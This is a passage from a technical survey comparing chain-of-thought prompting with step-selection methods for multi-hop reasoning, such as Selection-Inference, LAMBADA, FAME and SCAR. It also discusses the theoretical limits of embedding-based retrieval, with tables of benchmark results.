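The failure occurs because false links act as shortcuts. There are λ*n* phrases, so when η is around 1/(λ*n*), each phrase has about one false link on average. Short paths then join nearly all pairs of phrases, so a long true chain looks the same as no chain. Khashabi and colleagues simulated this with 2,855 entities and 4,682 links from the film section of Freebase, a database of facts. With three phrases per entity, path length stopped being informative at a false-link probability of about 0.0001.

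They connect these theorems to earlier experiments in which performance fell after two or three hops, and conclude that multi-hop methods of the time were very unlikely to get past a few hops. The theorems alone do not imply so low a limit, because the natural logarithm of 2,855 is about 8 and the constants are unspecified. The results also don't settle what happens over a wide range of noise levels. If at most 50 of the film concepts lay within *d* links of any one concept, the first theorem would require η to be below about three in a billion, while inference in the simulation starts to fail only when η is near one in ten thousand.

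The theoretical model also treats false links as random and ignores what each link means. In the third result, "every method" means every method that uses only the linguistic graph and the similarity test. A language model also has context and background knowledge, which can help it reject an implausible link. Long chains can also fail without this noise. ProofWriter's invented worlds have very little of it, but T5-11B's proofs were mostly wrong at five steps.

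### The limit from embedding dimension

Scorers that use embeddings also have a geometric limit. An embedding's dimension is the number of entries it contains. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions are necessary for every possible set of *k* documents out of *n* to have a query that retrieves it. All vectors have length 1, and the lowest-scoring document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it.

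Take two different sets. Each contains a document that the other lacks, and the two queries must rank those documents in opposite orders. This forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, yet all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of queries, and so the number of sets:

C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, so *d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

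Here *d* is the embedding dimension and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of possible sets. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, sets of 100 documents need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096 dimensions.

Multi-hop questions need far smaller sets. The formula gives a minimum of 19 dimensions for selecting any six of WorldTree's original 4,950 facts at once, and 4 for a loop that picks one fact at a time. These are only lower bounds, but they give little reason to expect dimension to be the main obstacle in step selection.

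Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test with 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Quokkas?" Exactly two descriptions answer each question. All the answers come from the same 46 descriptions, and the questions cover nearly every pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions found. The last three scorers are bi-encoders that represent each text with one vector, using their full 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps many vectors per text and matches each part of the query to the closest part of the document.

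| Scorer | 50,000 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word overlap) | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly when it read all 46 descriptions and all the questions together. Matching by word overlap worked well partly because the questions repeat the documents' wording. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for Qwen3 Embedding. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced the main pattern on LIMIT, with BM25 first, multi-vector models close behind and single-vector models far below.

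### The replies from 2026

Later work accepts that embeddings do badly on LIMIT but disputes that the number of dimensions is the cause. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older theorem that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough when each query has at most *k* relevant documents, which means five dimensions are enough for LIMIT. *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the minimum depends on *k*, not on the number of documents. Weller and colleagues acknowledge the older theorem in an appendix, but object that it allows differences in score too small for real computers to represent.

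Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, answer that objection. They show that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough for the widest possible gap in scores, up to a constant factor, so the requirement grows very slowly with the size of the collection. They also revisited an experiment in which Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any text, and needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents and sets of two. With a different training objective, correct ranking needed close to five dimensions, and that number barely depended on the number of documents.

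If dimension is not the cause, training might be. S and colleagues blame the unusual form of LIMIT's documents, which are long lists of unrelated items, and a mismatch between similarity and what the task counts as relevant. Further training on LIMIT raised their single-vector model's recall in the top ten from about 1% to 40%, and a multi-vector model's from 40% to 98%. Weller and colleagues reached only 2.8% with their own single-vector model. The two results are not directly comparable, because Weller and colleagues trained on questions that used different attributes from the test, whereas S and colleagues split LIMIT's questions at random. The further training also cut the single-vector model's recall on MS MARCO, a standard search test, by more than 40%.

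Dimension can still matter for more complicated queries. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied queries with several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. It constructed a case in which single vectors need a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the total size of a multi-vector representation grows only polynomially. This is compatible with the 2*k* + 1 result because *k*, the number of relevant documents, can be enormous here. On the paper's shopping test, ANDOR, multi-vector models still did about twice as well as single-vector models after further training.

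### Closeness in meaning and usefulness in a proof

Usefulness depends partly on what the other chosen passages have already supplied, as Jain and Garimella point out, so even a perfect measure of similarity would not measure it. A paraphrase of F1 would score about as well as F1 but add nothing once F1 has been chosen. "Tarn is not in Norland" is close in wording to "Tarn is in Norland" but has the opposite effect on the conclusion.

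In principle, a query vector could take all this into account. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested how far trained models are from doing so. The researchers left the document vectors unchanged and used the known answers to search for the best vector for each query. These vectors gave a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of the 20 datasets, while the vectors that trained models produced from the queries rarely reached 50%.

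The gap was especially wide on BRIGHT, where a document counts as relevant if it helps to answer a complex question, often without sharing the question's keywords. After further training, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall of 98.2% on the questions it had trained on and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues used one light form of training, so a better method might narrow the gap. But the result fits the Grey Harbour example, where a good third query existed but was hard to find. As with the theorems on chain of thought, a trained model may not find a solution even when one exists.

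### Predictions for each method

Several of these arguments lead to predictions that experiments can check by changing one condition at a time.

| Change | Chain of thought | Step selection |
|---|---|---|
| More hops | Fewer valid traces, but a slower decline if the model repairs its errors | Fewer valid traces, with a faster decline if the loop cannot discard a bad choice |
| More distractors that resemble the question | Some loss, since the model reads the facts together | A larger loss with single-vector scorers than with cross-encoders or language models |
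| A needed fact removed | More made-up facts, and some correct answers from memory | No made-up facts among the selected premises, but more wrong answers or abstentions |
| Only gold facts supplied | Made-up facts remain possible | Few selection errors, but inference errors remain |

S and colleagues found some early support for the prediction about distractors, at least for search. When they added a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific documents, single-vector recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%. The work on query vectors also suggests that, when steps are selected by similarity, rewriting the query after each hop should help more than using larger embeddings.

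Theory does not settle which method produces more valid traces overall. If both methods draw inferences equally well and the fact set is complete, the result depends on whether the scorer omits a needed fact more often than chain-of-thought prompting omits or invents one.

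## Experiments that run both methods on the same facts

Given the same facts, step selection usually produces sounder reasoning traces than chain of thought, but it doesn't reliably produce more correct answers. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and use models that predate today's reasoning models. In every test of selection, a language model makes the final choice of facts, so these experiments don't show how well embedding similarity would work on its own.

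### How Selection-Inference works

Creswell and colleagues use one pretrained language model for both halves of each step, with no further training. For the selection half, the prompt contains worked examples, the facts and the question. A program then scores each fact by its likelihood as the next piece of text:

score(*f*) = Σ log P(token | prompt, facts, question, statements already selected in this step)

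The sum runs over the tokens of fact *f*. The program takes the fact with the highest score, appends it to the prompt and scores the facts again to choose a second. On ProofWriter, some rules need one supporting fact and others two, so the program also scores the word "Therefore" alongside the facts and stops selecting when that word scores highest.

The inference half is a separate call that receives worked examples and the selected statements but not the question. The first sentence it writes joins the fact set as a new fact. In the Grey Harbour example, selecting F1 and F2 should lead to the inference that the film's director was born in Tarn. A second step could combine that with F3 to reach Norland.

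The comparison covered ten tasks, five of them from bAbI. Of those five, three were about where people and objects are, one was on deduction, and one was on induction, such as guessing an animal's color from others of its kind. The other five tasks were ProofWriter problems of depth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, where depth is the number of inferences in the proof. Every method had five worked examples. The chain-of-thought prompts used the same examples as Selection-Inference, with the selection and inference steps written as continuous reasoning.

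The table gives average accuracy in percent for models with 7 billion and 280 billion parameters. Figures in brackets are revisions from the 2023 conference version.

| Method | 7 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, written out | 2.94 | 31.19 (33.84) |
| Chain of thought, written out | 41.32 | 44.03 |
| Selection-Inference, written out | 58.75 | – |
| Direct answer, multiple choice | 57.31 (59.21) | 51.45 (52.94) |

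With Selection-Inference, the small model beat a model forty times its size that used chain of thought.

### The effect of the answer format

On the same questions, the small model's direct score rose from 2.94% to 57.31% when it chose from a list of answers instead of writing its own. A written answer counted only if its first sentence matched the reference, ignoring capitals and punctuation, so much of the difference probably comes from answers in the wrong form. A guess is also more likely to be right when the model chooses from a list.

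The revised figure for the same model choosing directly from a list is 59.21%, slightly higher than Selection-Inference's 58.75%, although Selection-Inference had the harder format. Creswell and colleagues still describe the direct model as significantly worse.

Format probably affected the comparison with chain of thought too. On ProofWriter alone, Selection-Inference scored 57.93%, while chain of thought scored 15.73% with the small model and 21.12% with the large one. The only possible answers were true and false, and Creswell and Shanahan note that the dataset pairs each statement with its negation, so answering "true" every time would score about 50%. Chain of thought scored far below that, probably because many chains ended without a verdict that the scoring could recognize. Selection-Inference was partly protected from this because the program recorded "false" if none of its inferences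 matched the statement in question, and that answer would be right about half the time.

If the overall average weights each task equally, the 42-point gap on ProofWriter accounts for roughly all of Selection-Inference's 17-point average lead over chain of thought. The lead on ProofWriter also shrank as problems got deeper. Selection-Inference was significantly ahead of every other method only at depths 0 and 1, where a proof needs at most one inference, so its lead on ProofWriter is weak evidence for an advantage in multi-hop inference.

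Selection-Inference also had the advantage of running for the minimum number of steps that each ProofWriter problem required, which someone with a new question would not know. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model's output determined when the reasoning ended.

### Sound steps on bAbI

Selection has a clearer advantage in the reasoning traces. Two researchers on the team checked 50 problems from each bAbI task for whether the selected facts were in the story, whether the selection was logically valid, and whether the inference followed. The table gives the percentage of problems that passed each check, with chain of thought first and Selection-Inference second.

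| bAbI task | Facts in the story | Valid selection | Correct inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one fact) | 82 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 52 / 96 |
| 2 (two facts) | 68 / 100 | 12 / 24 | 16 / 24 |
| 3 (three facts) | 6 / 100 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 2 |
| 15 (deduction) | 62 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 68 / 100 |
| 16 (induction) | 42 / 100 | 52 / 62 | 52 / 58 |

In one example, a model using chain-of-thought prompting was asked for the color of Julius, a frog. It wrote that Brian was a frog and was green, so Julius was green. But Brian was a rhino, and the other frog in the story was white. Selection-Inference cannot make this mistake in its selection step, because "Brian is a frog" is not in the list of facts it selects from.

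This guarantee was of little use on Task 3. All of the selected facts came from the story, but only 12% of the selections were valid and only 2% of the inferences were correct. The selector had to choose from about 52 sentences. The prompts also asked for all three facts in a single step, which may have made the task harder than necessary.

Fine-tuning the small model on single steps raised Selection-Inference's accuracy on ProofWriter from 57.93% to 78.95%. Choosing the facts was harder than drawing a conclusion from them. The inference half reached over 99% accuracy after only 300 training steps, while the selection half trained for 40,000 steps and still did worse on deeper problems.

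### Trained models, halting and search

Creswell and Shanahan built on this with separately trained models for selection, inference and halting. Their baselines were language models fine-tuned to write whole proofs, rather than models prompted to produce a chain of thought. One baseline wrote a proof and then an answer. Another wrote only the proof and passed it to the same kind of halter as the selection system's. All the models had 7 billion parameters.

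At each step, the system proposes *P* continuations of each of the *B* partial traces it has kept. A value model rates all *B* × *P* continuations by the probability that their latest step is "correct", and the system keeps the best *B*. Creswell and Shanahan trained the value model on steps from the gold proofs and on versions of those steps with one correct premise replaced by a random statement from the context.

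The table gives answer accuracy on ProofWriter in percent.

| System | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof and answer | 70.9 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| Whole proof, then halter | 97.0 | 93.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 79.9 |
| Whole proof, halter and search | 98.7 | 96.0 | 90.3 | 56.8 | 85.4 |
| Selection and halter | 98.3 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 38.4 | 78.3 |
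| Selection, halter and search | 99.4 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 63.4 | 88.1 |

Without search, selection did slightly worse than writing whole proofs, and the gap was widest at depth 5. At that depth, search improved selection by 25 points and proof writing by 12. This fits the prediction that a loop's performance declines faster as hops are added if it can't discard a bad choice.

These figures count "Unknown" as a wrong answer. When Creswell and Shanahan left those cases out, the selection system was almost perfect at every depth, so nearly all of its failures were abstentions. Someone who can look up the answer elsewhere is much better off with an abstention than with a confident mistake.

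The next table covers EntailmentBank without distractors (Task 1) and with them (Task 2), and gives the percentage of problems in which a system made up a fact. Dalvi and colleagues built EntailmentWriter to write entailment trees, and Creswell and Shanahan extended it to answer questions.

| System | Accuracy, Task 1 | Accuracy, Task 2 | Made-up facts, Task 1 | Made-up facts, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
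| Whole proof and answer | 64.6 | 7.8 | 10 | 60 |
| EntailmentWriter and answer | 50.0 | 35.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Whole proof, then halter | 78.5 | 60.3 | 15 | 23 |
| Whole proof, halter and search | 82.9 | 76.2 | 18 | 40 |
| Selection and halter | 72.4 | 55.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection, halter and search | 83.2 | 72.9 | 1 | 0 |

On the questions with distractors, the best proof writer was about 3 points more accurate than the best selection system, but the proof writer made up facts in 40% of problems. Ranking the two by answer accuracy alone would therefore put the system with less trustworthy reasoning first.

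Search made the proof writer more accurate, but it also raised the share of problems with made-up facts from 23% to 40%. This may be because the value model's training examples of bad steps contained the wrong statements from the context but no made-up ones, so the model was not specifically trained to give made-up facts low scores.

EntailmentWriter made up no facts on Task 2, even though it writes a whole tree at once. It refers to facts by label, as the selection system does, so labels can prevent made-up facts even in a single call. But they do not make the inferences sound. On ProofWriter, EntailmentWriter often ended with a conclusion that helped to answer the question but did not follow from the statements it had selected. The question could influence its conclusions, whereas the selection system's inference model is never given the question.

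### Random and incomplete facts

Creswell and Shanahan also checked whether the systems needed the supplied facts. For EntailmentBank, they replaced each question's facts with those of another question. For ProofWriter, they supplied the rules needed for the proof but removed the facts, so no valid proof was possible. A system that relies on the supplied facts should do much worse in both cases.

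| System | EntailmentBank, right facts | EntailmentBank, random facts | ProofWriter, complete | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Whole proof and answer | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter and answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

On ProofWriter, the model that wrote a proof and then an answer scored only about 4 points lower when every fact was removed. Its 60.4% at depth 5 is therefore weak evidence of how well it reasons. It was probably using patterns in the questions and rules, and its answer depended little on the proof it wrote first.

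The selection system lost 49 points, mostly because it output "Unknown" in 69.7% of cases. It still answered correctly in 29.5% of cases and wrongly in less than 1%. With no facts to reason from, it should have abstained every time. It must have got some of the answers from the rules, perhaps by treating the conclusion of an "if … then" rule as already true. Selection made the answers depend much more on the evidence, though not completely.

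### Working backwards from the goal

Kazemi, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested prompting more directly in *LAMBADA*. They ran chain of thought, Selection-Inference and their own method, also called LAMBADA, on the same model, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. All three methods used worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

Selection-Inference starts from the facts and reasons forwards. LAMBADA starts from the statement to prove and works backwards, a strategy that programs for formal logic have long used. In the RuleTaker example, the goal is to prove that Bob is green. The method proceeds as follows:

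1. Look for a fact that proves or disproves the goal. Nothing states Bob's color.
2. Find a rule whose conclusion matches the goal. "Rough people are green" does.
3. Replace the goal with the rule's condition, that Bob is rough.
4. Repeat. "Big people are rough" leads to a new goal, that Bob is big, and a supplied fact proves it.

The method has to prove every condition of a rule. It tries the shortest rules first and moves on to another if one fails. As a last check, it compares the rule's conclusion with the goal to see whether only one of them contains a "not". The search ends when the method proves or disproves the goal. If it runs out of rules or reaches a depth limit first, it answers "Unknown".

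Each new goal is a query about the unsolved part of the problem, and similarity scoring had no such query on Grey Harbour.

Kazemi and colleagues report relative improvements, so if chain of thought had scored 50%, an improvement of 44% would mean a score of 72%. In PrOntoQA, another set of invented deduction problems, several paths start from the facts but only one reaches the goal.

| Test, five hops | LAMBADA over chain of thought | LAMBADA over Selection-Inference |
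|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter with "Unknown" questions | 44% | 56% |
| PrOntoQA | 37% | 113% |

Dividing the two columns shows that chain of thought scored about 8% higher than Selection-Inference in relative terms on ProofWriter (1.56/1.44) and 55% higher on PrOntoQA (2.13/1.37). On PrOntoQA, Selection-Inference did worse than always giving the most common answer. Creswell and colleagues, who used much smaller models, found that Selection-Inference did better than chain of thought.

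Selection-Inference seems to fail because of how it searches, rather than because it is restricted to supplied facts. It picks one statement and then looks for another to combine with it, so it cannot correct a bad first pick. Each inference also adds to the set of facts, which makes the next selection harder. Kazemi and colleagues looked at five-hop ProofWriter problems where a proof existed but Selection-Inference answered "Unknown". Its five inferences were all different in only 29% of these problems, and in 7% it drew the same inference five times.

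Chain of thought often reached the right answer through an incorrect proof. On the version of ProofWriter without "Unknown" questions, its accuracy was close to LAMBADA's and hardly fell as proof depth increased. But when Kazemi and colleagues read its proofs for 50 five-hop problems it had answered correctly, only 28% of the proofs were correct, while LAMBADA's were mostly correct. In 48% of cases, chain of thought's main error was a made-up fact or rule, usually one that provided a shortcut to the right answer.

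The dataset allowed such shortcuts because most statements containing "not" were false and most others were true, so a model could often guess the answer from the wording. This may also be how Creswell and Shanahan's proof writer did so well without any facts. Adding the "Unknown" questions removes much of this clue, and chain of thought fell well behind on the data that included them.

When Kazemi and colleagues wrote the worked examples for chain-of-thought prompting backwards, from the goal to the premises, answer accuracy stayed about the same and the proofs got considerably worse. LAMBADA's advantage therefore depends on splitting the work into separate calls, not just on working backwards.

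Rule selection was again the weak point, with the lowest accuracy of LAMBADA's four parts when each was tested separately. With a smaller, 62-billion-parameter PaLM, the two parts that compare a goal with many facts or rules became much less accurate, while the other two stayed about as accurate. A stronger model may therefore help step-selection methods mainly by choosing facts and rules more accurately.

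Lee and Hwang (2025) argue in *SymBa* that LAMBADA is an incomplete version of backward chaining. In their system, a logic solver controls the proof and calls the language model only when the proof requires new information. They report significant improvements over their baselines on seven tests of deductive, relational and arithmetic reasoning.

### Right answers from unsound trees

*Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the widest gap between answers and reasoning. Its system, FAME, answers EntailmentBank questions using a large collection of science facts. It turns each answer option into a statement, tries to build an entailment tree for it, and chooses the option with the best-supported tree. At each step, a small language model called the controller decides whether to retrieve more facts, combine some it already has, or stop.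 FAME retrieves facts by cosine similarity between embeddings, but the controller selects which of them to combine.

FAME looks ahead before it commits to an action. It tries out sequences of actions and scores each resulting state by averaging two ratings: how valid the steps are so far, and how well the latest conclusion supports the answer option. To decide what to try next in state *s*, it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

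*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the action's estimated value, based on the states it has led to. *P* is the probability that the controller assigns to the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of earlier tries from that state, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of those that used this action. The second term is larger for actions to which the controller gives a high probability but which the system has rarely tried. The constant *c* is 0.2, and the search stops after 30 tries.

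For comparison, Hong and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to write an entailment tree as its chain of thought and gave ChatGPT a detailed description of the task. Three students judged the trees for 50 questions. A tree passed overall only if its facts were true, every step was valid and the conclusion supported the chosen answer. The answer itself did not have to be right.

| System | Facts true | Steps valid | Conclusion supports the answer | Whole tree passes |
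|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, chain of thought | 100 | 23.2 | 72 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 38.3 | 52 | 14 |
| FAME | 100 | 66.0 | 82 | 46 |

GPT-3 answered 86% of questions correctly and ChatGPT 92%. FAME, which uses a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, scored 67.1% on the full test set. The large models were better at answering the science questions but produced far fewer valid trees than FAME.

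The comparison is somewhat unfair to the large models. FAME's components were trained on EntailmentBank trees, while the large models were only prompted, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not have been the best possible. A step also failed if it merely repeated a premise, which is poor style in a proof but not misleading. However, the fact check tested whether a statement was true in the real world, so a true statement from the model's memory passed even if nobody had supplied it.

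Hong and colleagues also compared FAME with Creswell and Shanahan's published results. FAME scored 91.5% against 83.2% for selection with search on the gold facts alone, and 78.2% against 72.9% with distractors. Part of the gain came from looking ahead. On the development questions, with the same number of actions for each method, always taking the controller's highest-scoring action gave 59.1%, beam search 64.2% and FAME's planning 67.7%.

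### Questions without a fixed pattern

bAbI and ProofWriter problems follow a few templates, so five worked examples tell a selector a lot about what to look for. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, tried Selection-Inference prompting on HotpotQA and EntailmentBank with text-davinci-002. It did much worse than chain of thought, although Zhang gives no figures. The model often could not select the gold facts at all, and Zhang suspects that the lack of an obvious pattern was the reason.

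The chain-of-thought results do have figures. Zhang ran 100 questions from each set and varied the share of supplied facts that were gold.

| Measure (%) | All gold | Half gold | One-fifth gold | No facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correct answers | 83 | 74 | 73 | 40 |
| HotpotQA, found both gold facts | 100 | 76 | 66 | – |
| EntailmentBank, correct answers | 77 | 68 | 59 | 35 |
| EntailmentBank, recall of gold facts | 95.6 | 84.1 | 77.6 | – |
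| EntailmentBank, precision of gold facts | 95.2 | 64.8 | 50.8 | – |

Chain of thought also has to select facts, and distractors made it worse at this. On EntailmentBank, when four-fifths of the facts were distractors, about half the facts it used were not gold. Zhang found that it often chose facts that shared keywords with the question, the same weakness word-overlap scoring showed on Grey Harbour. Even so, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by only 10 points. In the hardest condition, it answered at least 7% of the questions correctly without both gold facts, so some questions evidently allowed a shortcut.

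### The benefit of separate steps

Selection systems usually call a model several times, while chain of thought calls it once, so some of selection's advantage might come from the extra calls rather than from the fixed set of facts. *Empirical Investigation of Neural Symbolic Reasoning Strategies* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to separate these effects, since none of its methods restricts what the model can write.

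One experiment used small T5 models trained on puzzles such as "A=1, B=2+A, C=3+B, D=2, C?", where D=2 is a distractor. The training puzzles needed one to five equations and the test puzzles up to twelve. One version of the model wrote the whole solution in a single call. Another wrote one step per call and received its earlier steps as input.

Writing one step per call was clearly more accurate on the longer puzzles. The model that wrote the whole solution at once tended to make it too short, as if it had learned the typical solution length along with the method. Separate calls can therefore help even without a selector.

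The order of the steps also mattered. At a depth of twelve, with one step per call, the model got 77.7% of answers right when it had learned to write only the shortest solution. It got 99.5% right when it had learned to work backwards from the target, and 98.3% when it solved every equation it could until it reached the target. Neither longer solution helped when the model wrote everything in one call, which matches Kazemi and colleagues' result for backward chains of thought.

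A closed list would still have prevented copying errors if a program inserted the original text by label, as in Creswell and Shanahan's system. Aoki and colleagues examined 32 errors on the longest puzzles by the model that wrote the shortest solution, and 53% of them began with a miscopied equation. But these were small models doing artificial arithmetic, and large models copy short statements much more reliably.

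### What differed besides the method

In each study, the methods differed in more than the restriction to supplied facts. The table lists the other main differences.

| Study | Training | Model calls | Search | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creswell and colleagues | Prompts only in the main comparison | One for chain of thought, several per step for selection | None | Chain of thought stops itself; selection runs for a preset number of steps |
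| Creswell and Shanahan | Selection trained on single steps, baselines on whole proofs | Several per step for selection; one call writes a whole proof | With and without, for selection and for one proof writer | Halter or step limit for selection; proof writers finish their own proofs |
| Kazemi and colleagues | Prompts only | One for chain of thought; at five hops, LAMBADA makes 11.8 times fewer than Selection-Inference | LAMBADA only | LAMBADA stops at a proof, a dead end or a depth limit |
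| Hong and colleagues | FAME trained on entailment trees, large models only prompted | One for the large models, many for FAME | FAME only | 30 tries for FAME |
| Aoki and colleagues | Same puzzles for all versions | One in total, or one per step | None | Model gives an answer or reaches a limit |

Search is the difference most likely to make these comparisons misleading. The selection systems that clearly did best in these studies all used search, while Selection-Inference, which did not, did worse than chain of thought in both later prompting comparisons. A fairer test would let chain of thought use a similar number of model calls, for example by writing several chains and keeping the one a verifier rates highest.

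### Reasoning models

None of these comparisons includes a reasoning model, so they do not show whether the gap remains today. Different parts of the gap also have different causes, and better models would not affect them all equally.

The answer scores are the most out of date. Some of chain of thought's low scores in 2022 probably came from answers in the wrong format, which is a much smaller problem for models trained to follow instructions. By 2023, ChatGPT was well ahead of FAME on answers. A current reasoning model would very probably do far better than the 41% and 44% in the first comparison, and five-step proofs may no longer be long enough to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

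A model could become more accurate without producing better traces. R1-Zero's training, for example, would have given the full accuracy reward to a right answer reached through a made-up fact. But a reasoning model can also re-check a premise against the supplied facts before it answers, which the older models seldom did. It would take an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

A useful experiment would test one reasoning model on the same facts under two conditions, once letting it reason freely and once letting it cite premises only by label. It would include problems that need more than five steps and some that have no answer, allow both conditions the same amount of computation, and check the proofs as well as the answers.

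## Experiments on choosing facts by similarity

When facts are chosen by similarity scores alone, they tend to become less useful as the chain grows. The most detailed evidence comes from science questions and small models from 2019 to 2023. Today's embedding models are far larger, but general-purpose ones still do badly at searches that need reasoning. Training them for such searches helps a lot, and so does having a language model write the queries.

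### SCAR: similarity plus past explanations

SCAR, Valentino and colleagues' system, explains a true scientific statement by choosing facts one at a time from WorldTree. The statement combines a question with its correct answer, so SCAR only has to find the explanation. For example, the statement might be that two sticks warm up when rubbed together because a force produces heat. Its explanation includes "friction is a kind of force" and "friction causes the temperature of an object to increase".

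Let *h* be the statement, and let *h*ₜ be the statement followed by all the facts chosen before step *t*. A fact *f* then scores

score(*f*) = λ × [cos(*s*(*f*), *s*(*h*ₜ)) + cos(*d*(*f*), *d*(*h*ₜ))] + (1 − λ) × pw(*f*, *h*)

Here *s* turns a text into a BM25 vector and *d* turns it into an embedding. The last term, explanatory power, measures how often the fact has explained similar statements:

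pw(*f*, *h*) = Σ sim(*h*, *h*ₖ), summed over the similar statements *h*ₖ whose explanations contain *f*

The similar statements are the *K* training statements closest to *h* by BM25. Suppose two of them are about friction, with similarities to *h* of 0.7 and 0.5. A fact that appears in both of their explanations gets an explanatory power of 1.2, and a fact that appears only in the second gets 0.5. Valentino and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.89 and *K* = 80. Explanatory power therefore has a weight of only 0.11, but it can be the sum of up to 80 similarities.

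The embeddings come from a bi-encoder based on BERT, an early transformer. Valentino and colleagues trained the bi-encoder on about 1,000 WorldTree explanations. For each gold fact, the training data also included five wrong facts that closely resembled it.

On the test questions, SCAR reached a mean average precision of 56.22%, compared with 43.01% for plain BM25. An earlier system that added explanatory power to BM25, but did not use embeddings or work step by step, scored 50.83%. The best cross-encoder scored 57.07%, but it took 9.6 seconds per question, about 50 times as long as SCAR's 0.19 seconds.

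Valentino and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately on a smaller set of questions, with different numbers of steps. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Scorer | Precision, 1 step | Precision, 2 steps | Precision, 6 steps | Correct answers, 1 step | Correct answers, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 45.99 | 47.77 | 47.66 | 48.23 | 33.18 |
| Bi-encoder | 41.98 | 42.17 | 36.64 | 54.42 | 50.00 |
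| Bi-encoder and BM25 | 51.53 | 54.52 | 55.87 | 59.29 | 44.69 |
| Full SCAR | 57.10 | 59.20 | 59.36 | 60.62 | 57.96 |

Only the bi-encoder became clearly worse at ranking facts as it took more steps. Its score fell from 42.17% at two steps to 36.64% at six, while the score for word overlap stayed nearly the same after the second step.

Question-answering accuracy, however, fell with more steps for every scorer. For each multiple-choice question, Valentino and colleagues built an explanation for every option, added up the scores of its facts and chose the option with the highest total. With word overlap, accuracy after four steps was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. With the combination of bi-encoder and BM25, accuracy fell by nearly 15 points, although the rankings had improved with more steps. Accuracy probably fell because the ranking test supplies the correct answer, whereas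 in question answering the wrong options get explanations too. Some facts can closely match a wrong option, and each extra step adds another fact's score to that option's total.

Full SCAR held up much better. Its score fell from 60.62% to 57.96%, a net loss of six questions if the set had 226, as the percentages imply. Explanatory power is probably the main reason for this stability, because it depends only on the original statement and stays the same as facts accumulate. It also helped most with long explanations. All versions did about equally well when the gold explanation had one fact, but with more than ten facts, SCAR was 13.46 points ahead of the combination of the bi-encoder and BM25.

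This protection against drift requires a collection of similar questions with existing explanations. Someone who starts with a new fact set and no worked examples would have only the similarity terms.

### Reading the chosen facts together

*Autoregressive Reasoning over Chains of Facts with Transformers* (Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens, 2020) presents the cross-encoder that narrowly beat SCAR. The model takes the question, its correct answer, the facts chosen so far and one candidate as a single text, and scores the candidate. The highest-scoring candidate joins the explanation, and the process repeats.

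Scoring every fact this way at every step would be too slow, so the system considers only a neighbourhood made up of the *k* facts closest to the question and the *k* closest to each fact already chosen. This neighbourhood grows with the chain. Cartuyvels and colleagues measured closeness by word overlap, giving extra weight to rare words. They also tried embeddings from BERT and Sentence-BERT, but the neighbourhood included more of the gold facts with word overlap. They attribute this to WorldTree's consistent vocabulary, so the advantage may not hold for collections with less consistent wording.

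The system also learns when to stop. At each step, it scores the current explanation with nothing added, and it stops if that score is higher than every candidate's. SCAR has no such test and, in its best setting, takes four steps for every question, although WorldTree's explanations can have as many as 16 facts.

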